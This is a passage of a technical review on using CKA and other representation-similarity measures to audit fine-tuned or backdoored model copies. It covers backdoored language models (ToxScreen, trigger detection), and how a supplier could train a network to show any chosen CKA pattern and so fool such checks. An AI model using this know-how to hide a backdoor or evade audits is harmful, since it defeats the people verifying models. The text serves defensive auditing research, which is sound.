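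Dropping the outlying tokens isn't always right, however. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* used CKA to choose which layers of a model to merge. For Mistral-7B, the compressed model predicted text better when CKA used every token than when it used averages, and the paper attributes this to information in the outlying tokens. For the other two models, averages worked better. Calculating the score both with and without the outlying tokens is therefore sensible when comparing an original model with its copy.

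### A trace in unrelated text

A model's activations on clean text can sometimes reveal what it was fine-tuned on, but CKA may discard that information. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all samples.

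Adding this average difference back into the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. The team also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five chances to query the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, with fifty chances.

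Centring removes the average difference at one position because it is a shift common to all the samples. CKA calculated only at that position could therefore be 1 even when subtracting the average activations reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. This subtraction takes very little work once the activations have been recorded, so there is little reason to calculate CKA alone.

The trace is much weaker when the training data is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Attackers also usually mix clean examples with triggered ones, so a backdoor could leave a much fainter trace in unrelated text than the false facts about cakes did.

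## Similarity scores and behaviour

A similarity score describes a network's activations, but users mostly care about its outputs. Two networks can score close to 1 and behave differently, or score close to 0 and give almost the same answers. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity scores by how well they track behaviour. A good score should change only when what a network can do changes.

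### Deleting what a layer knows

Their simplest experiment used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They took one layer's activations and deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier's accuracy, called probing accuracy, indicates how much usable information the layer still holds.

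The team counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score more than retraining BERT from a different random start did. The table gives the results for the last layer, where probing accuracy was 80% before any deletions and guessing would give 50%. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to combinations of neurons that account for more of the layer's activity.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probing accuracy by then |
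|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Measured by CKA, a layer that had lost about 745 of its 768 components was therefore no more different from the original than the same layer in a retrained network. That difference is a lenient threshold for an altered copy, which normally stays much closer to its original than a retrained network does. A user could notice smaller losses by comparing the altered copy with harmless fine-tuned copies instead.

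Projection-weighted CCA is so sensitive that, across five pairs of BERT models, it put layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of the same network. CKA did much better on this test, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one layer's activations until they lie as close as possible to the other layer's, then measures the gap that remains. If X and Y are the centred activation tables, each divided by its own Frobenius norm, the squared distance is

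d = 2 − 2‖X′Y‖\*

where ‖ ‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The result is 0 when a rotation makes the two layers match exactly, and it can't exceed 2. For the four-input layer with neuron 1 tripled, X′Y had 6 and 2 on its diagonal before normalisation, and the norms of the two tables are 2 and √20. The nuclear norm is therefore 8/(2√20), or 0.89, and d is 0.21.

Procrustes distance gives small directions more weight than CKA does. A direction with a tenth of the spread of the largest one has a hundredth of its weight in Procrustes distance and a ten-thousandth in CKA. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a thousand others have 0.01 each, so that the small ones hold ten elevenths of the total variance. If two networks share only the large direction, CKA is 0.91, while the nuclear norm is 0.09 and the Procrustes distance d is 1.82.

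### Correlations with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each, they chose the most accurate network or layer as a reference and ranked the others by their distance from it and, separately, by how much their accuracy differed from it. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings shows how well the score tracks behaviour.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
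|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and training seed | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
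| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA was best when the layers came from different depths, and projection-weighted CCA was best for deleted components and fine-tuning seeds. Procrustes distance was never far behind the best score and had the highest average, 0.58, only slightly above CKA's 0.56. All the scores did badly in the last two rows and on image classifiers trained from different seeds, where the correlation with accuracy on corrupted photographs was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

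The fourth row is the most relevant to altered copies, because its 100 models all started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. The team computed the similarity scores on ordinary sentences only, so the activations for ordinary inputs did reflect a difference in behaviour that ordinary test accuracy missed.

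This result is only mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a backdoor without the trigger. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. These differences also arose by chance, whereas an attacker may try to leave as little trace as possible on clean inputs.

### High scores from unlike networks

Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, one had memorised the same photographs with random labels, and one was untrained, with random weights. CKA was high between the early layers of the first network and those of the other two. But the filters in those layers looked completely different, and linear probes confirmed that they weren't equally useful.

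The likely reason is that a layer of random filters roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. If the inputs have a participation ratio of 10, two unrelated layers of 64 random linear neurons have a CKA of about 0.85 with each other, because both still resemble the input. A high score in the first layers of a copy is therefore weak evidence that its filters still work as they did in the original.

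A change made after the layers being compared can also alter a network's behaviour. In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which means making a trained network forget something, in this case one class of image. Their simplest method leaves the feature extractor (everything before the final classifier) unchanged and adds a projection after it that removes the direction belonging to that class. Accuracy on the class fell from 95% to 0% on CIFAR-10. CKA between the feature extractors before and after unlearning would be exactly 1 at every layer, since they are the same.

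### Low scores from networks that behave alike

CKA can be lowered without training the network or changing its outputs. In the digit classifier, one could multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The neuron's activations become ten times larger, but the next layer receives the same input. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, rescaling one neuron this way lowers CKA to 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating neurons can push the score all the way towards zero.

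Davari and colleagues showed that training can produce almost any pattern of scores in a network's CKA map, a grid that gives the CKA between every pair of layers. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. The procedure put less weight on matching the map when validation accuracy fell too far, and more weight otherwise.

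| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also trained networks whose CKA maps formed pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They then made the CKA maps of wide ResNet-34 classifiers match the map of a narrow network, which removed from the maps the large blocks of near-identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues had studied. Accuracy was 93.7% to 93.9% before this change and 93.2% to 94.1% after it.

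The training procedure did not specify how to reach its targets. In the network trained to make all layers similar, training moved the representations of a group of images from one class away from the rest, which is the kind of change the subset-translation theorem covers.

Two networks with equal accuracy can still make different predictions, although the first training goal did push the copy's outputs towards the original's. The maps also compare layers within one network, whereas a user checking a download would compare the copy with the original. But that score comes from the same formula, so a supplier who has the original could presumably train for it too.

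A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier will behave well, and a low one doesn't prove tampering. Keeping the probe inputs secret may not help much, because the team drew the maps from images it had not used in training and the manipulation still carried over.

### When CKA is reliable

Davari and colleagues advise using several similarity measures together, including Procrustes distance. They write that it is "not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA" or over recent work that uses it, and note that some of the changes they describe may not occur in many applications. Their warning is mainly about models whose training was unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, such as downloaded pre-trained models.

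Le and colleagues make a positive case for CKA. They need a score that ignores the accidental differences between two training runs, and they prove that stretching a layer's neurons by slightly different amounts lowers CKA only slightly. One can make this precise. If the most stretched neuron grows s times as much as the least stretched one, linear CKA can't fall below

2s/(1 + s²)

To prove the bound, let bᵢ be the square of neuron i's stretch, scaled so that every b lies between 1 and s². Then (bᵢ − 1)(s² − bⱼ) is never negative. Multiplying it by the squared dot product of the two neurons' centred activations, adding over all pairs and rearranging gives the bound. For s = 1.1, the minimum is 0.995, so uneven stretching of up to 10% barely lowers the score. The minimum is 0.8 for s = 2 and 0.20 for s = 10, and the example with 100 neurons scores 0.20.

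CKA also gave sensible results when Le and colleagues knew exactly how two models differed. They trained one ResNet-18 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and another from scratch on nine of them. CKA between the two was 0.97 on images of the nine shared classes and 0.26 on images of the missing class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two scores were much closer, at 0.78 and 0.60.

Part of the gap may come from comparing nine classes with one. Within a single class, CKA only measures differences between images of that class, and separately trained networks may disagree on those anyway. Computing CKA on one of the shared classes would give a fairer comparison.

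CKA also ranked the unlearning methods differently from accuracy. FCS cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.7%, yet its CKA with the original network on that class was still 0.51. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the class, left accuracy at 15% with a CKA of only 0.21. Le and colleagues consider such disagreement useful because a network that no longer predicts a class may still contain information about it. CKA therefore measures something that accuracy misses, but it can't replace accuracy.

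### Model stitching

Model stitching tests the compatibility of two networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and measuring the combined network's accuracy. A small connecting layer, usually a linear map plus a constant, converts the early layers' activations into inputs for the later layers. The weights of the original layers stay fixed. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the one that supplied the later layers, the early layers' activations contain the information the later layers use.

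*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes two ways to fit the connecting layer. Direct matching brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's on the same inputs. Task loss matching trains the connecting layer so that the combined network's outputs are correct, or so that they match the second network's outputs.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, on which CKA is based, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. This gives some theoretical reason to expect stitching and CKA to agree. However, the bound only limits how badly well-aligned networks can do when stitched together, so poorly aligned networks may still do well.

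Similarity scores and behaviour often disagree in experiments. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the layer-matching test on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers. The table shows how often each method matched a layer to its counterpart in a separately trained network.

| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
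| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 66% | 12% |
| Stitching, task loss matching | 35% | 10% |
| Procrustes distance | 19% | 18% |

Procrustes distance performed poorly, despite its good results in the 2021 benchmarks. Task loss matching failed even when Balogh and Jelasity stitched layers within a single ResNet-18. In 36% of cases, a layer's similarity score was higher with some other layer than with itself. They attribute this to the connecting layer, which learns to produce activations unlike any that the later half of the network normally receives, but that it still classifies correctly.

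In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on different tasks and different kinds of data into image classifiers. Random noise also worked when it had a cluster for each class, since the connecting layer can learn to map each cluster to the right answer.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) tested something closer to a backdoor in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a classifier on photographs with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class. The classifier did little better than guessing on ordinary photographs. Yet when they stitched it to a normal classifier at a deep layer and tested the stitched model on photographs with the pixel, the two classifiers still appeared highly similar.

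To fix this, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations at the chosen layer almost match those for a real photograph. They then fit the connecting layer on these images, using the second network's responses as the target. If the first network uses only the pixel, the images need only reproduce the pixel, and a normal classifier won't recognise them. Measured this way, the similarity between the pixel-reading classifier and the normal one fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues also computed CKA on such images and found that it could differ considerably from the stitching result.

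An altered copy usually doesn't need a connecting layer, because its neurons have kept their numbering. Its early layers can feed directly into the original's later layers, so there is no trained connecting layer that could learn a shortcut. The reverse combination is also worth testing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that stitching often works in one direction and fails in the other, because one network has discarded information that the other keeps.

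### Benchmarks since 2024

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 similarity measures, six tests and 14 network designs. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

Two of the six tests concern behaviour directly. For each design, the team trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They correlated the similarity of each pair's last hidden layers with the difference in accuracy or in individual outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) added new measures to the benchmark. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure's similarity scores and the differences in accuracy, with the sign set so that higher is better.

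| Network | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | CKA over several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.35 | 0.10 |

With 45 pairs, a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 could easily be chance. By that standard, CKA on the last hidden layer correlated convincingly with accuracy only for SmolLM2 and ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 correlation was weaker. For the language models, CKA correlated more strongly with individual outputs, at 0.48 for BERT and 0.52 for SmolLM2.

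SmolLM2 is also the only network in the table whose ten versions all came from one pre-trained model. In the 2021 results, correlations were also much higher among copies of a single BERT than among models with different pre-training. Similarity scores may therefore be more informative for altered copies of one model than their overall results suggest. The evidence is weak, though, because the networks and tasks also differed between these comparisons.

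The last column shows a method by Khandaita and Gerken that combines layers before comparing networks. It turns each layer's Gram matrix into a matrix of probabilities of stepping from one input to another, multiplies these matrices across layers and computes CKA on the result. On the antonym test, where every measure had failed in 2021, it raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41. However, layers spread across the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting individual outputs, and someone checking a suspicious model wouldn't know in advance which to use.

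CKA has also shown some relation to more complex behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between the CKA of two language models and how they behaved when interacting. These trends appeared with all four versions of CKA tested.

Perhaps no similarity measure works in every case. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses linear networks, where the mathematics is exact, as their weights drift without changing what they compute. RSA scores between these networks fluctuate unpredictably unless extra constraints force a single internal solution.

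The shortcut test is the most relevant to backdoors of the six tests in *ReSi*. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial features to the training data that revealed the label, with a different reliability for each group of models. They checked whether models from the same group scored as more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet-18 but only 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64. Every probe input contained one of the artificial features, an advantage that someone without the trigger would not have.

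## How large a change counts as large

A CKA of 0.95 between an original model and its altered copy means little without a baseline. Two completely unrelated layers can score 0.9, and a harmlessly fine-tuned copy can score less than 0.95. Unrelated layers provide a baseline for judging whether the two networks have anything in common. Someone checking for an attack normally wants to know whether the change is unusual, which they can judge by comparing the score with those of harmlessly fine-tuned copies.

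### Unrelated layers can score 0.9

The bias that raises CKA between unrelated tables of weights also raises it between unrelated activations. For random activations of p neurons on n inputs, CKA is again about p/(n + p). With 900 neurons, that is 0.90 for 100 inputs, 0.47 for 1,000 and 0.08 for 10,000.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias mainly to the diagonals of the Gram matrices. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is positive in both networks. With 900 neurons of variance 1, each diagonal entry is about 900. The other entries are typically about 30 in size and are as often negative as positive. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives about 81 million, which comes from the 100 diagonal products because the off-diagonal ones roughly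 cancel. Doing the same with either matrix and itself gives about 90 million, because the off-diagonal entries are squared and add about 9 million. CKA is therefore about 81/90, or 0.90.

The bias also makes real changes look smaller. Suppose the copy's activations are the original's mixed with enough random noise to lower the true CKA to 0.5. With 100 inputs and 900 neurons, the usual estimate would be about 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

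This bias alone can determine the shape of a layer profile. The first layer of the digit classifier has 9,216 outputs for each image, and the third has 512. If the activations were random noise, two unrelated networks tested on 1,000 images would score 0.90 in the first layer and 0.34 in the third. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the networks start out alike and then diverge.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar problem when they compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered the usual CKA score.

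### Debiased and minibatch CKA

The standard remedy is to leave out the diagonals. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1′K̃1)(1′L̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1′K̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones, so 1′K̃1 is the sum of all the entries of K̃. The first term multiplies matching entries and adds them up, as before. The other two terms have the effect of centring without using the diagonal.

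Debiased CKA replaces each HSIC in the CKA formula with this estimate. The result can be negative, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests it was about zero for both random and shuffled data. A small bias remains because CKA has no exactly unbiased estimator. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, adding noise to language models' activations raised the usual CKA score but not the debiased one.

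Debiased CKA still needs a reasonable number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one network's n inputs are shuffled at random, debiased CKA has a mean of zero and a mean square of 2/(n(n − 3)). Chance scores are therefore typically about 0.014 from zero for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. For four inputs they are typically about 0.71 from zero, so the score is useless. For example, the four-input layer with neuron 1 tripled had a CKA of 0.78 but has a debiased CKA of exactly 1.

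Chun and colleagues show that using only some of a layer's neurons causes the opposite error, making debiased CKA too low, especially when the participation ratio is high. If two layers match perfectly and each has a participation ratio of 100, recording a different random 100 neurons from each gives a score of about 0.5. Neuroscientists can't avoid this error because they record only a fraction of the brain's neurons, but someone with two model files can use every neuron, or at least the same ones in both.

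The activations for a whole dataset may not fit in memory, so Nguyen and colleagues used minibatch CKA. They split the inputs into batches of 256, computed the three HSIC values for each batch, averaged each value over all batches and then took the ratio. They went through the test set ten times, with new batches each time, and they prove that the method converges to the score for the whole dataset.

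Minibatch CKA needs the unbiased estimate. With the usual biased one, two unrelated layers of 900 noisy neurons would score about 0.78 in batches of 256 inputs, and adding more batches wouldn't lower the score.

### Shuffling the inputs

One can also measure the baseline directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. compute the score with the inputs correctly paired;
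2. shuffle the rows of one network's activation table, so that its activations for one image sit opposite the other network's activations for a different image, and compute the score again;
3. repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times;
4. take the 95th percentile of all the scores, including the real one, as the threshold t.

The calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is the real score and t is the threshold. If s is below t, the calibrated score is zero. With a threshold of 0.90, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.5, and a perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real score. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

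The shuffles have to preserve any grouping in the inputs. If the probe set contains ten frames from each of 100 videos, for example, shuffling all 1,000 frames freely would break up similarities that don't come from the networks, and the threshold would probably be too low.

For linear CKA, the average of the shuffled scores has an exact formula, which statisticians knew from work on the RV coefficient. Shi and colleagues write it as

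√(PR of the original × PR of the copy) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the layer's activations on these n inputs. The baseline therefore depends on how many directions the activations effectively use, and the number of neurons matters only through that. Random noise in 900 neurons has a participation ratio of about 89 on 100 inputs, which gives 89/99, or 0.90 again. Trained layers often use far fewer directions. A layer with a participation ratio of 10 has a baseline of only 0.01 on 1,000 inputs, whether it has 50 neurons or 5,000.

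### Which trends survive calibration?

Calibration led to a dispute in 2026 about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that they do, even when one network processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models, scoring each pair by the highest CKA between any layer of one and any layer of the other. This score's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a score based on whether the two models give each input the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models come to place the same inputs close together, but that there is little evidence that they arrange the inputs alike overall.

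Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration method may have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the highest score over all layer pairs depends on the pair with the largest baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If larger models' layers have higher participation ratios, calibration subtracts more from their scores. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

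| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remained because its raw scores grew faster than its baseline. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four families. The trends in debiased CKA changed by at most 0.06.

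This is a good reason to doubt the original conclusion, but not enough to reverse it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, so even a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six. One of Shi and colleagues' own predictions also failed, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, preprocessing the activations differently was enough to reverse the trends in both scores.

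Comparing a network with an altered copy of itself avoids most of this trouble because the copy's layers correspond to the original's. We don't need to search for the best match, so each layer can have its own baseline.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Both networks see the same images, and even random filters largely preserve the similarities between those images, so part of the score can come from the images themselves. Neither debiasing nor shuffling corrects for this. Shuffling destroys this shared similarity along with any other correspondence between the networks, so it can't be used to measure how much of the score came from the images.

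In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18, then compared their first layers on 20 photographs. CKA was higher between the two random networks (0.99) than between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 (0.95). Estimator bias may also have raised both scores, because the sample was so small.

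Their correction computes a third Gram matrix, K⁰, from the raw pixels. It then subtracts from each layer's Gram matrix the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best:

K − aK⁰, where a = (sum of products of matching entries of K and K⁰) / (sum of squared entries of K⁰)

The remainder is the part of the layer's similarities that the pixels don't explain. It may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, so Cui and colleagues remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it before computing CKA. As expected, the corrected score was lower for the random networks (0.43) than for the fine-tuned copy (0.72).

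The correction also helped with models fine-tuned on different kinds of data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting its layers to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA with the original model and the language's similarity to English was −0.36, so CKA tended to be lower for languages more like English, the opposite of what they expected. The correction raised the correlation to 0.92. For image models fine-tuned on photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, the correlation rose less, from 0.80 to 0.90.

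The correction helps mostly in the early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, the raw score identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how they had made the random networks, and the corrected score identified all of them. In the last two blocks, neither score identified any. The correction assumes that the pixels' influence is a simple additive part of each Gram matrix, which is less plausible after many layers.

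### Why a copy needs a different baseline

As with p-values for Spearman correlation, beating the shuffled baseline is too easy for a copy that started from the original's weights.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a CKA score of 0.02 between layers when the rows were shuffled. It also compared two models that shared a starting point but had learned to output the robot's movements in different ways. The cosine similarity between their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, at least 0.98 up to layer 28, and 0.92 to 0.94 in the last layer. Cosine similarity isn't on the same scale as CKA, but any of these similarities would look very high beside a chance level near zero.

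*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA to compare two fine-tuning runs of one language model, and attributed the similarity it found to their shared starting weights. An attacked copy also starts from the original model's weights, which raises its CKA score against the original. If a layer's shuffled baseline is 0.01, copies scoring 0.95 and 0.60 both pass the permutation test with the smallest possible p-value, even though training changed the layer by very different amounts.

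### The benign control

A benign control starts from the same original network as the attacked copy but is fine-tuned on clean data. The amount of data, learning rate and number of training steps should be the same for both. A study should train several controls, each with its own random seed, because two runs on identical data don't end with identical weights.

The training method can change a layer more than the training data does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, models trained in the same way on different sets of robot tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 in the last layer, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 when the training method differed. An auditor who took 0.97 to 0.99 as the normal range would have flagged a harmless model because it was trained differently.

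Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had the same problem with a score computed from weights, which measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's response to each token in its vocabulary. The token rankings from two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the pattern came from the original model. The method found triggers only after Khilar expressed each token's score as a number of standard deviations above its average in a handful of clean copies. Even then, a version of the test flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those copies' settings. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms.

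The amount and quality of the training data can also matter. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained networks separately on noisy data and measured how well their representations agreed on which inputs were neighbours. Agreement fell as noise increased, and was lowest at an intermediate amount of data, near the point where a network can only just fit its training set. Fine-tuned copies may behave differently, but matching their data is easy and avoids the risk.

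Wrong labels count as noise, so in a dirty-label attack either the trigger or the false labels could change the network. This makes it harder to choose a control. Two extra copies of the network would separate the effects, one trained on the triggered images with their true labels and the other trained on the same share of false labels without the trigger.

A related design compares the attacked copy with a clean copy instead of with the original. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes CKA at each layer between a language model fine-tuned on corrupted data and one fine-tuned on clean data. This leaves out the changes that any fine-tuning on the task would cause. But two clean copies also differ from each other, so the fair baseline is CKA between pairs of clean copies.

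Someone who has only downloaded a model usually doesn't know how the uploader trained it. The best they can do is train controls with several plausible settings and treat the whole range of scores as normal, which makes a modest attack harder to notice. Kadir and colleagues carried out the attack themselves and knew every setting, so they had less excuse for leaving out the control.

### An illustrative example

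The numbers in this example are invented. An attacked copy has a CKA of 0.93 with its original at one layer. Ten benign copies, trained with the same settings but different seeds, score 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96.

The attacked copy scores 0.93. Two of the ten benign copies changed more than it did, and one changed by the same amount. The benign scores average 0.941 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the attacked copy is only about two thirds of a standard deviation below average. Four of the eleven copies, including the attacked one, score 0.93 or less. This gives a p-value of 4/11, or 0.36, so the score doesn't distinguish the attacked copy from the benign ones. If the benign copies had all scored between 0.985 and 0.995, a score of 0.93 would have been very unusual, but it still wouldn't have shown that the change was malicious.

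Ten controls are also too few for a strong result. Even if the attacked copy had scored lower than all ten, the p-value would have been 1/11, or about 0.09. A test with one attacked copy needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. Repeating the attack, where possible, achieves a low p-value with fewer copies. If five attacked copies all score lower than each of five benign copies, the p-value is 1/252, because there are 252 ways to choose five copies out of ten.

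Testing many layers makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 layers and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one would be 64% if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the true figure is probably lower. A simple fix is to compare the attacked copy's largest drop at any layer with the largest drop for each benign copy. The attacked copy's drops are measured in standard deviations of the benign scores, and each benign copy's drops are measured the same way against the other benign copies.

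### Uncertainty over seeds and inputs

A similarity score varies with the training seed and with the choice of probe inputs, and a study should report these two sources of variation separately. More inputs can't make up for too few seeds, because a million images can give a very precise CKA for one trained network, but they don't show what CKA another training run would have produced.

A report shows variation across seeds most clearly by giving every copy's score, or at least the range, the standard deviation and the number of copies. To measure variation across inputs, one can split the probe set into several separate subsets, compute debiased CKA on each and report the spread. All the copies should be scored on the same subsets, because some subsets lower every copy's score, and comparing the attacked and benign copies within each subset cancels much of that variation.

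The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, works badly with debiased CKA because it draws n inputs at random from the original n and allows repeats. When an input appears twice, its similarity to its duplicate is off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where debiased CKA doesn't remove it. A bootstrap sample contains on average n − 1 such entries, nearly as many as the n diagonal entries that debiased CKA leaves out, so most of the bias returns.

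CKA scores vary more between kinds of images than within one kind. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network and tested whether CKA reliably rated the less noisy version as more similar to the original. To pass, the less noisy version needed a higher average score, and the intervals of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the two averages could not overlap. They repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. CKA passed 65% of the time on different images of the same kind, but only 18% of the time across 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and low contrast. Their correction for the inputs raised these figures to 80% and 29%. An interval computed from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the score on another.

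### Backdoored models beside clean ones

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For every configuration, they also trained a clean copy as a control, using the same data without the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data for most of the attacked models, so those controls were trained on about a tenth less data.

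In a summary of the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared layers by the strength of the "refusal direction" rather than by CKA. This is the direction in a layer's activations associated with refusing a request. It is a natural place to look for a difference because some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. They plotted the strength at every layer for six language models, each with one clean copy and four backdoored ones.

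In most of the six cases, the backdoored profiles were almost identical to the clean one, and in a few they ran slightly lower through the middle layers. Hughes and colleagues judged that the gap "seems unusable as a detector". The backdoors worked well, so a weak attack doesn't explain the small gap. CKA might have shown a larger difference because it takes in every direction of variation, but it would also have picked up more of the harmless variation between training runs.

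## Which layers change and which layers matter

A layer profile plots a similarity score for each layer of a network, from first to last. The lowest point in a profile of weights is roughly where the attacker changed the network, but the lowest point in a profile of activations is often elsewhere, because later layers inherit the change. Neither kind of profile can establish that the changed layers caused the new behaviour; doing so requires experiments that intervene in the network.

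### How an early edit shows up later

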